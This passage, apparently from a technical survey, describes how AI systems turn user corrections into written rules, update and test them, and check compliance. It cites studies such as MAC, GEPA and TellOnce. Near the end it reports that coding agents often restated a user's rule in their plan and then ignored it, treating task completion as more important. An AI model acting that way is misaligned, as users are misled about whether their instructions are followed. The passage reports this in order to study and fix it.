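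The researchers put the feedback in the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small model, and told it to apply the feedback only where relevant. They measured how far its behaviour differed from that of the same model without the feedback, with 1 as the largest possible change. Its behaviour changed by 0.68 in the right direction on prompts the feedback applied to, and by 0.50 on the other prompts, where it should not have changed at all. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied reduced the unwanted change to 0.25, but also reduced the wanted change to 0.40.

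Stephan and colleagues' remedy was to train the model's weights. GPT-4 wrote prompts inside the feedback's scope and others just outside it. They then trained the model to prefer answers that followed the feedback on the in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers elsewhere. This gave a wanted change of 0.56 and an unwanted one of 0.15. Someone who can only edit written rules cannot use this method. The results from prompting alone are still relevant, because a written rule also reaches the model as text in its prompt. They show that a model can apply an instruction where it doesn't belong even when told to be selective. The exact figures are a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger than Mistral-7B. Prompts just outside a new rule's scope are still a good way to check it, since errors of scope are most likely to show up there.

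Overgeneralisation therefore has two possible causes, which need different repairs. If the model limits the contract email to three sentences under the rule "Keep emails to three sentences", the rule is too broad and the system should amend it. If it does the same under "Keep status emails to three sentences", the rule was already right and the model has failed to follow it.

### Comparing a correction with the existing rules

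Suppose the system settled on the rule "Keep status emails to three sentences." A few weeks later, the user corrects the system again. The table shows five things she might write and the rule text that should result from each.

| Her message | Relation to the rule | Rule text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Too long again." | Restates it | "Keep status emails to three sentences." |
| "Always mention a budget overrun, even if that takes a fourth sentence." | Refines it | "Keep status emails to three sentences, but add a fourth if the project is over budget." |
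| "Give me a full page this time." | Contradicts it once | "Keep status emails to three sentences." |
| "The team wants more detail. Write a full page from now on." | Replaces it | "Write about one page for each status email." |
| "And stop signing off with 'Cheers'." | Raises something new | The old rule, plus "Do not end status emails with 'Cheers'." |

When feedback restates an existing rule, a system that writes a rule after every complaint would add a duplicate such as "Keep status emails short", even though the problem was that the model broke the existing rule. Someone might later change the three-sentence limit without updating the duplicate. When feedback replaces a rule, the old rule may remain in the set. The model would then have to write both three sentences and a full page, much like the chatbot in the ConstitutionMaker study that alternated between recommending ten hotels and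 one.

After comparing a correction with the stored rules, Zhou and colleagues' system can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, add a new one, or put off the decision. It stores an exception with the rule it modifies, so the sentence about budget overruns would not become a separate rule. Every update must rest on the user's own words, and the system may remove a requirement only if she has explicitly withdrawn it. These restrictions make the system unlikely to delete a rule because it misread a complaint, but a rule can also stay in force long after the user has stopped caring about it, because she never mentioned it again.

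The researchers tested these decisions on 16 held-out corrections from the real logs of three users, including restatements, refinements, replacements, new requirements and messages that combined several corrections. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. Most errors occurred when several rules had similar meanings. In the status email example, such an error could attach the exception about budget overruns to a rule on monthly reports. The next status email would still leave out the overrun, and the monthly report would change for no reason the user could see.

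Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test with 2, 47, 197 and 497 rules in the rule set. The system still found the affected rule whenever there was one, and it chose the right kind of update in 13 to 15 of the 16 cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and a 95% confidence interval for 13 successes runs from about 57% to 93%. Errors can also build up over long use. If each update independently had a 13-in-16 chance of being entirely right, ten updates in a row would all be right only about one time in eight. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly tested updates in isolation, not over long interactions in which a user's preferences keep changing.

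### Narrowing and widening a rule

Refining a rule after a correction can make it apply in fewer cases or in more. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes these changes for formal safety rules, which flag dangerous actions by agents. Each rule combines yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command destroys files. In the table, φ is the rule's current condition, p is one more test, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The last column applies the same edits to the three-sentence rule.

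| Edit | In logic | Reach | Three-sentence rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | φ becomes φ ∧ p | Narrower | "Keep status emails to the project team to three sentences." |
| Add an exception | φ becomes φ ∧ ¬p | Narrower | "Keep status emails to three sentences, unless a deadline has moved." |
| Drop a condition | φ ∧ p becomes φ | Wider | "Keep emails to three sentences." |
| Add a branch | A second condition, ψ, also triggers the rule | Wider | "Keep status emails and meeting reminders to three sentences." |

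The type of mistake determines the direction of the repair. If a rule applied where it should not have, it needs narrowing. If it failed to cover a case that it should have covered, it needs widening. One of the examples in *AutoSpec* starts with a rule that flags every destructive command. The rule raises false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, so the first edit adds an exception for those. It still misses deletions that an agent carries out with a Python function called rmtree, so the second edit adds a branch:

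(destructive ∧ ¬temporary) ∨ rmtree

where ∨ means "or". The exception belongs only to the first part of this rule. If an agent uses rmtree on a temporary folder, the rule flags it, and the user gets the same kind of false alarm that the first edit was meant to remove. The same thing can happen in ordinary language. If the rule on status emails has an exception for moved deadlines and someone adds a separate sentence about meeting reminders, it is unclear whether the exception covers the reminders too.

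Rules written by experts can be too strict or too lenient. Ma and colleagues used 291 labelled records of agents at work, 191 from agents running code and 100 from simulated household robots. On the code records, the experts' rule flagged 31 safe records and missed one unsafe record. On the robot records, it flagged no safe records but missed 35 unsafe ones. AutoSpec chose edits by scoring them on labelled records. This reduced the errors to two false alarms and no misses for code, and to four false alarms and three misses for robots. The robot figures appear to cover all 52 unsafe records in the data, so they may include some that AutoSpec used to choose the edits.

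An added condition can never widen a rule in formal logic, but it might in ordinary language, because the model has to interpret the condition. For example, if a rule says "unless a deadline has moved", the model has to decide whether a one-day delay counts. A model might even take an exception for client emails to mean that the rule covers every other kind of email. Someone who edits a written rule can therefore use the table to predict the effect of a change, but should still check it on a few cases.

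### Recording reasons and asking for approval

It is easier to amend a rule if one knows why it is there. In the team that Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe, engineers turn accepted comments from code reviews into rules in a shared instruction file. Each rule has an identifier and a record of its scope, its reason, the date, and the comment or event that led to it. A similar record for the three-sentence rule might look like this:

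- Rule: Keep status emails to three sentences.
- Scope: Weekly status emails to the project team.
- Origin: User's reply to a draft, "Too long. Keep it to three sentences."
- Reason: Not given.

The limit's scope should depend on why she wants short emails, which she didn't say. If it's because the team reads them on phones, the limit should probably cover everything she sends to the team. If it's because little happens in a week, the limit should cover only status emails, and perhaps not those about busy weeks.

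When a comment shows that a rule is too broad or too narrow, the team rewrites it under the same identifier instead of adding another. The team had one real conflict between rules. Rule 1 required agents to release every resource of a certain type after use, while Rule 8 required them not to release network clients from a shared factory, which were of that type. The engineers resolved this by narrowing Rule 1. This was fairly easy because the software framework determines which behaviour is correct. No similar standard would settle a disagreement between two colleagues who want status emails of different lengths.

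Over four weeks and 11 sessions, the team's list of behavioural rules grew from 5 to 18. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake after the team had written rules against them, and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". That total matches a count of all the sessions that followed each rule (eight for a rule written in the third session, for example), whether or not the agent had a chance to make the mistake. Only four of the sessions were mainly about writing code. The study also had no control group, as the researchers point out. It shows that a team can keep such records during normal work, but it provides little evidence that the rules prevented the mistakes.

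Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed ZORO for programmers who direct coding agents in ordinary language. The agent must show evidence that it has followed the rules the user chooses to enforce, and the user can attach notes to that evidence while the agent works. At the end of the task, a language model uses the notes to propose new wording for the rules, and the tool marks the differences from the old wording. The user accepts, edits or rejects each proposal, and only accepted changes enter the rule set.

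One participant in their study had a rule against exposing personal data, which the agent applied so strictly that it left out a field containing customer identifiers. She narrowed the rule by adding a note listing what did and did not count as personal data in her project. She could write the note only because she had seen the agent misapply the rule.

Twelve experienced programmers used ZORO for two tasks each. They carried 56 rules over from the first task to the second. The agent had applied 43 of these correctly the first time, and the participants refined the other 13. In the second task, the agent applied 12 of those 13 correctly. This is the most direct evidence that refining rules helps, but the second task was different and nobody tested the original wordings on it, so some might have worked unchanged. In a separate controlled evaluation of 36 sessions, ZORO raised the share of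 rules that agents followed from 51% to 80%. That evaluation left out the revision step, so the improvement came from building the rules into the agent's plan and enforcing them. The researchers also found that many of the remaining failures came from gaps or ambiguities in the rules, which is a good reason to revise them.

Approving rules takes effort. Five of the 12 participants reported a higher mental load from the amount of text and from switching between ZORO and the coding agent. So it makes sense to ask the user for confirmation only when the possible readings of her feedback would produce different results on work she actually does, and she might not notice a mistake. The question should be about that difference, such as "Should this apply to client emails too?" If she sees only "Keep emails to three sentences", she may approve it because she is thinking of status emails. If the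 rule will go into a file that colleagues share, they need a say as well.

### Small changes and growing rule sets

A system can make the right decision about every correction and still lose rules when it saves the updates. The simplest way to save an update is to give a model the whole rule set and the new lesson and have it write a fresh version. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong for an agent that kept notes on how to do its work and had a model rewrite them at every step. The agent's tasks came from AppWorld, a test set with simulated applications such as email and file storage.

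| Point in the run | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In one step, the model replaced the notes with a summary less than 1% as long, and the agent did worse than it had with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They report it as a case study, so it is unclear how often it happens, but any system that rewrites its entire rule set after each correction takes the same risk.

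Their remedy is to store the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model call extracts lessons from the agent's work, and another turns them into a few additions or amendments. An ordinary program merges these into the notes, so no model has to reproduce the unchanged items. With this method, adding an exception for budget overruns could not accidentally delete the user's rule on British spelling.

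On AppWorld, the new system averaged 56.1% without access to correct answers, compared with 51.9% for the system that rewrote its notes and 42.4% for the agent alone. The two systems differ in other ways too, so small changes to the notes may account for only part of the improvement. Small changes also cost less than full rewrites, at $2.90 against $17.70 on a task that involved labelling financial documents. However, storing lessons as separate items does not make them correct. On the same financial task without correct answers to learn from, the new system scored 67.3% and the older one 68.3%, both below the unaided model's 70.7%.

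If a system only ever adds rules, the set keeps growing and the relevant rules become harder to find. Zhou and colleagues' system gives the model only the rules it selects for a task. With 47 rules, it selected 93.3% of the relevant ones, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. Models also follow rules less reliably when given many at once. The price of a longer prompt may matter less, since providers can store text that stays the same between requests and charge less for it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this reduced the cost of input by 82.6%.

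Ten programmers whom Ma and colleagues interviewed before building ZORO described the same problem. They admitted that they kept adding rules without refining the old ones, and one said that when the file gets too bloated, the agent starts "applying things where it shouldn't". Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team did not yet have this problem. Its instructions came to about 6,250 tokens, and it added no behavioural rules in the fourth week. But its policy is to refine rules rather than remove them, and four weeks is too short to show the policy's long-term effect.

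Merging and deleting rules can keep a set small, but either can remove a rule the user still needs. Zhang and colleagues' system removes duplicates by comparing the meanings of items. Such a comparison might treat "Keep status emails to three sentences" and "Keep status emails to the board to three paragraphs" as duplicates, although the user needs both. The counts of helpful and harmful uses can help identify rules that might be worth deleting, but they are less reliable for rules that seldom apply. "Ask before deleting files in the shared folder" might go unused for months, and the user would still want it in place the next time an agent tries to delete files there.

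## Searching for rule changes and testing them before adoption

Each update so far has started from one correction. A team that has collected hundreds of errors can instead have a program propose changes to the rules, score each change on cases with known right answers, and keep the ones that help. The program can try far more wordings than a person would, but the more it tries, the more likely one is to score well by luck. The team therefore needs a stricter test than whether the score went up.

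### Changing one rule at a time

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, built a program of this kind, whose full name is Multi-Agent Constitution Learning. Its main task is to mark private information in documents, such as names and dates in court judgments. It starts with no rules and 160 documents with labels that show which phrases are private. It works through them in batches of eight:

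1. Annotate. A model reads the eight documents with the current rules in its prompt and lists the phrases it considers private.
2. Sort the errors. An ordinary program compares the list with the labels. It separates the phrases the model missed from those it marked wrongly, and keeps some of the text around each.
3. Choose. A second model call looks at the errors and the current rules, and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Its prompt recommends adding a rule when the model misses phrases that no rule covers, editing one that is too broad or too narrow, and removing one when wrongly marked phrases dominate.
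4. Draft. Another call writes the new rule or rewrites the chosen one. It sees earlier rejected attempts, and it must not copy private phrases from the documents into the rule, because that would only memorise the answers.
5. Re-score. The model annotates the same eight documents again under the changed rules.
6. Accept or retry. The change enters the rule set only if the score rises. If it doesn't, the program drafts again with more randomness, up to a fixed number of times, and then leaves the rules as they were.
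7. Validate. After every five batches, the program scores the current rules on 16 other documents. At the end, it returns the version that scored best on these.

For the status emails, a batch could be eight writing requests, each with a note on whether the three-sentence limit should apply.

MAC learned nine rules on average. A typical rule for court documents is to mark specific dates of personal events, such as births and deaths, but not vague references such as "on a day in June".

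### Rewriting the whole prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes a less structured approach, in which a model rewrites the prompt as free text. GEPA keeps a pool of complete prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs it on a few training cases. A model then reads the full record of those runs, works out what went wrong and writes a new version. If that version does better on the same cases, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

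GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that scored highest on at least one validation case. It picks at random, favouring prompts that lead on more cases. A prompt that handles one rare kind of request well can therefore be chosen even if its average score is low. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt overall.

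GEPA raised the same model's average score on six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. MIPROv2, an earlier program that searches for instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt, reached 47.8.

GEPA suits user feedback better than MAC in one respect, because it can pass written comments, such as a grader's explanation of a low mark, to the model that revises the prompt. MAC works only from the difference between outputs and labels. GEPA's drawback is that it has no mechanism for keeping the prompt organized. In Thareja and colleagues' experiments, a prompt it wrote for court documents gives the same six strategies twice under different headings.

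### Which approach works better

Thareja and colleagues tested all three programs on three kinds of document and three sizes of model, given here in billions of parameters. The scores are F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked phrases that are private) and recall R (the share of private phrases that the model marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table multiplies it by 100. A phrase counts only if it matches the label exactly.

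| Documents | Model size | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3 | 36.00 | 12.70 | 13.15 |
| Legal | 7 | 55.10 | 52.05 | 38.61 |
| Legal | 14 | 67.30 | 50.09 | 44.31 |
| Finance | 3 | 30.10 | 11.89 | 9.81 |
| Finance | 7 | 37.50 | 22.51 | 22.34 |
| Finance | 14 | 45.50 | 28.75 | 26.80 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 9.70 | 16.47 | 12.47 |
| Healthcare | 7 | 20.10 | 12.94 | 16.75 |
| Healthcare | 14 | 26.70 | 16.77 | 20.60 |

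MAC won in eight of the nine settings, but lost to both rivals on healthcare documents with the smallest model. Thareja and colleagues suggest that this model could not diagnose errors across the 49 overlapping types of information in those documents.

The healthcare scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. In another experiment, the researchers tested MAC's rules with and without labelled examples added to the prompt. The setup without examples should be the same as in the table, but its healthcare scores were about 17, 10 and 16 for the three model sizes, instead of 9.7, 20.1 and 26.7. By these scores, MAC roughly ties with GEPA at the smallest size and scores below both rivals at the other two. MAC still leads on legal and finance documents. Differences of this size are not surprising, because there were only 16 test documents of each kind and the model's outputs vary from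 run to run.

The budgets were probably unequal, too. Each program was meant to get 480 model runs, but three passes through 160 documents use all 480 in step 1, so the figure seems to leave out the re-scoring in step 5. GEPA's limit, by contrast, covers every run it scores. GEPA's developers gave it between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task with Qwen3 8B.

The biggest obstacle to using MAC on real corrections is that it needs labels. A label set shows every error in a document, but a user who complains usually points out only one. Labels can also differ from what users want. The labels for the healthcare documents treat 55% of the text as private, so MAC learned to mark even subtypes of heart failure. A hospital with a narrower idea of privacy would find many of MAC's rules wrong, even if they scored well. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that if the score doesn't match the real goal, MAC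 may learn rules that improve only the score.

Two later comparisons of rule-by-rule editing with GEPA had conflicting results. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the prompt into numbered steps with rules under each, and had a model change one part at a time. With 2,000 scored runs per task for each method, SEPO averaged 61.9% over 14 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 58.8% for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B it led by 2.2 points, and its prompts were less than a fifth as long as GEPA's. Much of the lead with Llama came from one task, sorting words alphabetically, where SEPO led by 18.9 points. Without that task, its average lead would be about 2 points.

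GEPA did better than SkillOpt in a study by researchers who had developed neither method. SkillOpt makes small additions, deletions and replacements in a document of instructions. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested both methods on two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised the share of correct answers by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen, while SkillOpt raised it by 0.4 and 3.6. On questions that require facts from several texts, neither method improved on a one-line prompt.

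Rule-by-rule editing therefore has no proven advantage in accuracy. The better reason to prefer it is that a team can trace the effects of each change and undo it separately.

### How useless changes pass a test

Suppose a program tests a useless rule change on eight emails. Two of the eight verdicts still change because the model's output varies from run to run, and each is equally likely to have become better or worse.

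| What happens to the two verdicts | Probability | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Both get better | 25% | Two more passes |
| One gets better, one gets worse | 50% | No change |
| Both get worse | 25% | Two fewer passes |

A program that accepts any improvement will accept this change 25% of the time. If it tries five useless changes and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

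1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

The retries in step 6 of MAC are extra tries of this kind, although they are not fully independent because they all use the same batch. MAC's finer scoring makes the problem worse because exact ties are rare: eight of its legal documents contain about 465 private phrases. A useless change that alters a few verdicts will therefore raise the score about half the time. With five independent tries, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

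MAC's rule sets probably include some rules that passed testing by luck. The first three rules MAC learned for finance documents with the 7-billion-parameter model are all instructions to mark names, and the second adds nothing to the first. The second rule may have passed by luck, although repeating an instruction might also make a small model more likely to follow it.

Even a real improvement on the batch may not carry over to other documents, because the program wrote the rule to fix errors in that batch. The validation documents help to catch this, but every use of them is another chance to be lucky. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how large a gain luck alone will produce when a program tries k useless changes on n cases and keeps the best:

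expected gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between each case's new and old scores. For SkillOpt's run with DeepSeek on the factual questions, σ was 0.323, n was 100 and k was 20, which gives a gain of 7.9 points.

The researchers also simulated the gain that luck alone could produce. They took the real differences between old and new scores, subtracted the average gain and flipped the signs at random. They kept the best of 20 such results and repeated this 20,000 times. The median of these best results was a gain of 5.9 points, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic.

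SkillOpt accepts a change only if it beats the best score so far on a separate set of selection cases. The table compares its gains on those cases with its results on test questions it had never used.

| Model | Task | Gain on selection cases | Change on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Factual questions | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mathematics | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Factual questions | +15.6 | −3.2 |
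| Qwen3.8-27B | Mathematics | +6.0 | +3.6 |

In the first row, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits for a gain of less than one point, far less than chance would usually produce. Some of the loss on the test may have come simply from adding an instruction document, because the baseline prompt had none.

Two gains of the same size can differ in how easily luck could have produced them. SkillOpt and GEPA each gained six points on mathematics with DeepSeek. SkillOpt's gain was the best of 20 tries on 50 problems, where luck alone gives a median of 6.2 points, and almost none of it remained on the test. GEPA's gain, on a score that includes format and reliability, came after only three tries on 100 problems. Luck would produce more than 4.9 points there only 5% of the time, and GEPA kept 4.4 of its six points on the test. A team should therefore record how many changes it tried as well as the score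 of the one it kept.

Even that is not enough, because the 15.6-point gain with Qwen looks too large to be luck and still turned into a loss. The questions used for selection, or the model's running conditions, may have differed from those in the test. Only a final test on fresh cases would have revealed the problem.

The score that guides the search may also be unsuitable for judging the result. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) describes a search for prompts that select studies for research reviews. The score deliberately allows some irrelevant studies so that fewer relevant ones are missed, so the paper reports ordinary measures on held-out cases separately.

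### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a model obeys the three-sentence limit in 80% of cases under the old wording and in 90% under the new one. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding one, in either direction, where none exists. If it tests each version on different cases, it needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

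cases per version, or about 200. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Smaller differences need many more cases. To tell 85% from 90% takes about 680 per version.

Few published comparisons of these methods are that large. Thareja and colleagues also tested MAC on tool calling, in which a model turns a request into several correct commands to other software. MAC scored 87.5%, GEPA 86.0% and MIPRO 84.5%. These scores are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a test with 200 cases. MAC would then have got three more cases right than GEPA. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of 1.5 points between the two would take about 8,000 cases per program.

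A team can reduce the number of cases by testing both versions on the same ones. Some emails are easy to keep short and others are hard, and with different cases, one version may happen to get more of the hard ones. With the same cases, only those on which the two versions get different verdicts matter. If d is the share of such cases and g is the net gain, the team needs

n ≈ (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²))² / g²

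cases. The next table applies this formula to an improvement from 80% to 90%.

| Cases the new wording fixes | Cases it breaks | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 76 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

The last row is what one would expect if a case's verdicts under the old and new wording were independent. Pairing then doesn't reduce the number of cases needed per version, though the team only has to collect one set of 200 instead of two. A narrow change to one rule should be closer to the top rows, because it leaves most outputs about the same. With 108 cases, the team has to generate and check 216 outputs instead of about 400.

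Giummarra and colleagues used a paired test that works for any kind of score. They computed the difference between the two versions on each question, randomly flipped the signs of these differences 10,000 times, and counted how often the new total was at least as large as the original.

A small team can do a simpler version by hand. If six verdicts change and all six are improvements, the probability that all six would go in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. With five out of five, it is about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

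None of these calculations accounts for the model's randomness, which can lead it to write three sentences for an email today and five for the same email tomorrow. Running the model twice with the old rules on the same cases takes little effort and shows how much the score varies from randomness alone.

### Testing a rule for ambiguity

A rule can also fail because people or models interpret it differently. If a rule says to keep status emails "reasonably short", readers will disagree about whether five sentences is short enough. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) presents a way to measure such disagreement and rewrite the rule to reduce it.

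Each reader in their method is a language model that answers yes or no to whether the response in a conversation complies with the rule. They used two kinds of panel, one with five different models and the other with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, given 12 sets of instructions on how to interpret rules, adapted from principles that American judges use. For example, a "narrow" reader is instructed to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, while a "broad" reader is instructed to consider what the rule is meant to achieve.

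If a share p of the readers answers yes, the disagreement for that conversation is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

a measure known as entropy. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. With 12 readers, one dissenter gives 0.41 and three give 0.81. The average of D over many conversations measures how ambiguous the rule is in practice.

He et al. tested 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's published principles, on real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in over 85%.

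To rewrite rules, the researchers took the five that caused most disagreement among the 12 readers. For each, they collected conversations with a disagreement of at least 0.9, which means that at least four readers differed from the rest. The loop then ran as follows:

1. A smaller model receives the rule and three of these conversations, and writes ten possible revisions.
2. The 12 readers apply each revision to a separate set of difficult conversations.
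3. The revision with the lowest average disagreement replaces the rule.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early when a round reduces the average by less than 0.01.

The researchers also trained a model to revise rules, giving it a higher reward when the readers agreed and when the new text stayed close to the original. The table shows the average disagreement on 5,000 held-out conversations for the selected revisions, most of which were written by trained models.

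| Subject of the rule | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but they don't show that the new rules are right. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revision only forbids a response to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe complies with the revision, but arguably not with the original, because it doesn't oppose torture. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this difference may account for much of the improvement. The revision also allows the model to stay neutral when torture does come up.

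In a more extreme example, the loop without training turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that every response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. When seven people checked the loop's revisions of the five rules, a majority thought the meaning had survived in only one. For a model trained on all five rules together, a majority thought the meaning had survived in all five.

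Readers' agreement about a rule is separate from whether the rule is what the user wants, as three possible rules for the status emails show.

| Rule | Do readers agree on what it requires? | Is it what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep status emails reasonably short." | Often not | Roughly |
| "Keep status emails to three sentences." | Mostly | Yes |
| "Keep everything you write to three sentences." | Yes | No |

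A search that minimises disagreement would select the third rule over the other two. It would also select a rule that almost no output can break, because readers would always agree that the output follows it. To guard against both outcomes, the test needs cases the user has already judged, including some the user found unacceptable.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a rewrite that passed both kinds of test. Seven models judged whether a support agent had collected the right address details from customers who needed a replacement card. The original instructions were about 12 lines long and didn't specify which conversations the question applied to. GEPA used human reviewers' explanations to expand them to about 80 lines, which tell the model to check first whether the customer needs a new card and whether anyone has to post it. Agreement between most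 pairs of models rose from almost zero to above 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy on held-out cases also improved.

An ambiguity test can be small. He et al. found that three or four ways of reading a rule captured most of the disagreement among all 12. The readers were all the same model, though, so their agreement is only weak evidence that people would agree, and a user may still notice a problem they all missed.

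### A test procedure

A team can combine these checks into a test and run it before adopting any rule. The test needs four kinds of cases, shown here for the rule "Keep status emails to three sentences."

| Kind of case | Example | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering case | The status email she complained about | It has at most three sentences |
| Near miss inside the scope | "Let the team know where we are with the launch" | It has at most three sentences |
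| Near miss outside the scope | An email asking the team to send in their own status reports | It includes all the instructions they need |
| Old case | A letter to a customer in Leeds | It uses British spelling |
| Old case | A request to tidy the shared folder | The assistant asks before deleting files |

The near miss inside the scope doesn't contain the word "status", so it can show whether the model applies the rule too literally, while the one outside the scope does contain it and can show whether the model applies the rule too widely. The old cases are a regression test, which in software means re-running earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. They should include at least one case for every existing rule, as well as the cases that led to past corrections.

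The test then has six steps:

1. Write down which cases should change and what result would lead to rejecting the rule. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* requires about 80% of a new grammar rule's corrections to be right. A rule with 30 right and 5 wrong would pass, and one with 50 of each would fail. The team should also test any reordering of the rules separately.
2. Run the triggering case several times under the old rules. If the fault doesn't come back, the case can't show that the new rule cures it.
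3. Run the triggering case and the near misses several times under the new rules. Ask a few readers, human or model, whether each output complies with the new rule, and reword the rule if they disagree.
4. Run the old cases under both versions and list every verdict that changed.
5. Look at each newly broken case. An average can hide a serious one. If a change fixes five spelling mistakes but makes the assistant delete a file without asking, the score rises by four cases and the team should still reject it.
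6. If the team tried several wordings, run the winner on cases that played no part in choosing it.

SEPO automates much of steps 4 and 5. After each edit, it records which examples the edit fixed and which it broke, and gives both lists to the model that proposes the next edit. Ma and colleagues included this record because a system given only the current failures cannot distinguish an old problem from one that its last edit caused, and tends to respond to both by adding more rules.

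One person's memory file will never have 200 test cases, but a few well-chosen ones can still catch the most frequent errors. If a rule spoils half of the emails outside its scope, a test on four such emails has a 94% chance of showing at least one failure. If it spoils one in ten, the test needs 29 emails to have a 95% chance. A team should therefore write most of its cases for the rules where a rare failure would do real harm, such as the one on deleting files.

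The verdicts also need checking. If a program or a model gives them, someone has to compare a sample with human judgements, as Zhou and colleagues did for the automatic checks in *TellOnce*. The user's own verdicts can go out of date, because people revise their criteria as they see more outputs.

After adopting a rule, the team adds the triggering case and the near misses to the old cases, so that later changes have to pass them too. If the user then asks for a full page every week, the team has to update the expected results along with the rule, or the change she asked for will fail the test.

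## Getting the model to follow the rules it has learned

A rule that passes every test before adoption can still fail in use, because the model may not act on it even when it is in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues call this the access-compliance gap. To measure it, they extracted 142 cases from about two months of one user's transcripts with coding agents. In each case, an agent had gone against one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its debug files before finishing. One author labelled the checks and a second audited them. The other 123 cases supplied the rules and memories. The table shows compliance averaged over six models.

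| What the agent received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections, retrieved by a memory program called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

Without any rules, agents did what the user wanted in almost a third of cases, so the full list of rules prevented only about a third of the violations that occurred without it. Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no difference. The 29 checks and six models gave about 174 verdicts, so one percentage point is about two verdicts.

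The exact percentages apply only to this user. They may be lower than usual, because Zhou and colleagues kept only preferences that had caused repeated friction, which are probably harder for agents to follow. The last row combines two changes, clearer conditions and checking, so the diagnostic cannot separate their effects.

When agents failed, they often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then finished the task without applying it. In other cases, they treated the preference as less important than completing the task. For example, an assistant could write "keep it to three sentences" in its plan and still send seven. Improving its memory would not fix this.

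### Turning a rule into a check

TellOnce, the system Zhou and colleagues built, tries to close the gap by checking the agent's work against the rules. It works in five steps:

1. Learn. A background program turns a correction into a rule.
2. Compile. A model decides how the system can check the rule. An ordinary program can check a few simple rules that apply everywhere, such as a word limit. For most others, a model does the checking, and this step specifies when the rule applies, what evidence the checker needs and what counts as a violation. If no reliable check is possible, the agent still receives the rule as text.
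3. Validate. The compiler writes three to nine examples of compliance, violation and cases where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels agree and the check itself gives the right verdict on every example. It can revise a failed check up to three times.
4. Select. Each time the user sends a message, a model picks the rules that apply, and the agent receives them with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence.
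5. Check and revise. Checks can run before an action, after the agent changes a file, and before it delivers its reply. A failed check can block the action or send the work back for revision, up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal against a verdict once per delivery. If the evidence is insufficient, the verdict is "unknown", which neither triggers a revision nor counts as compliance.

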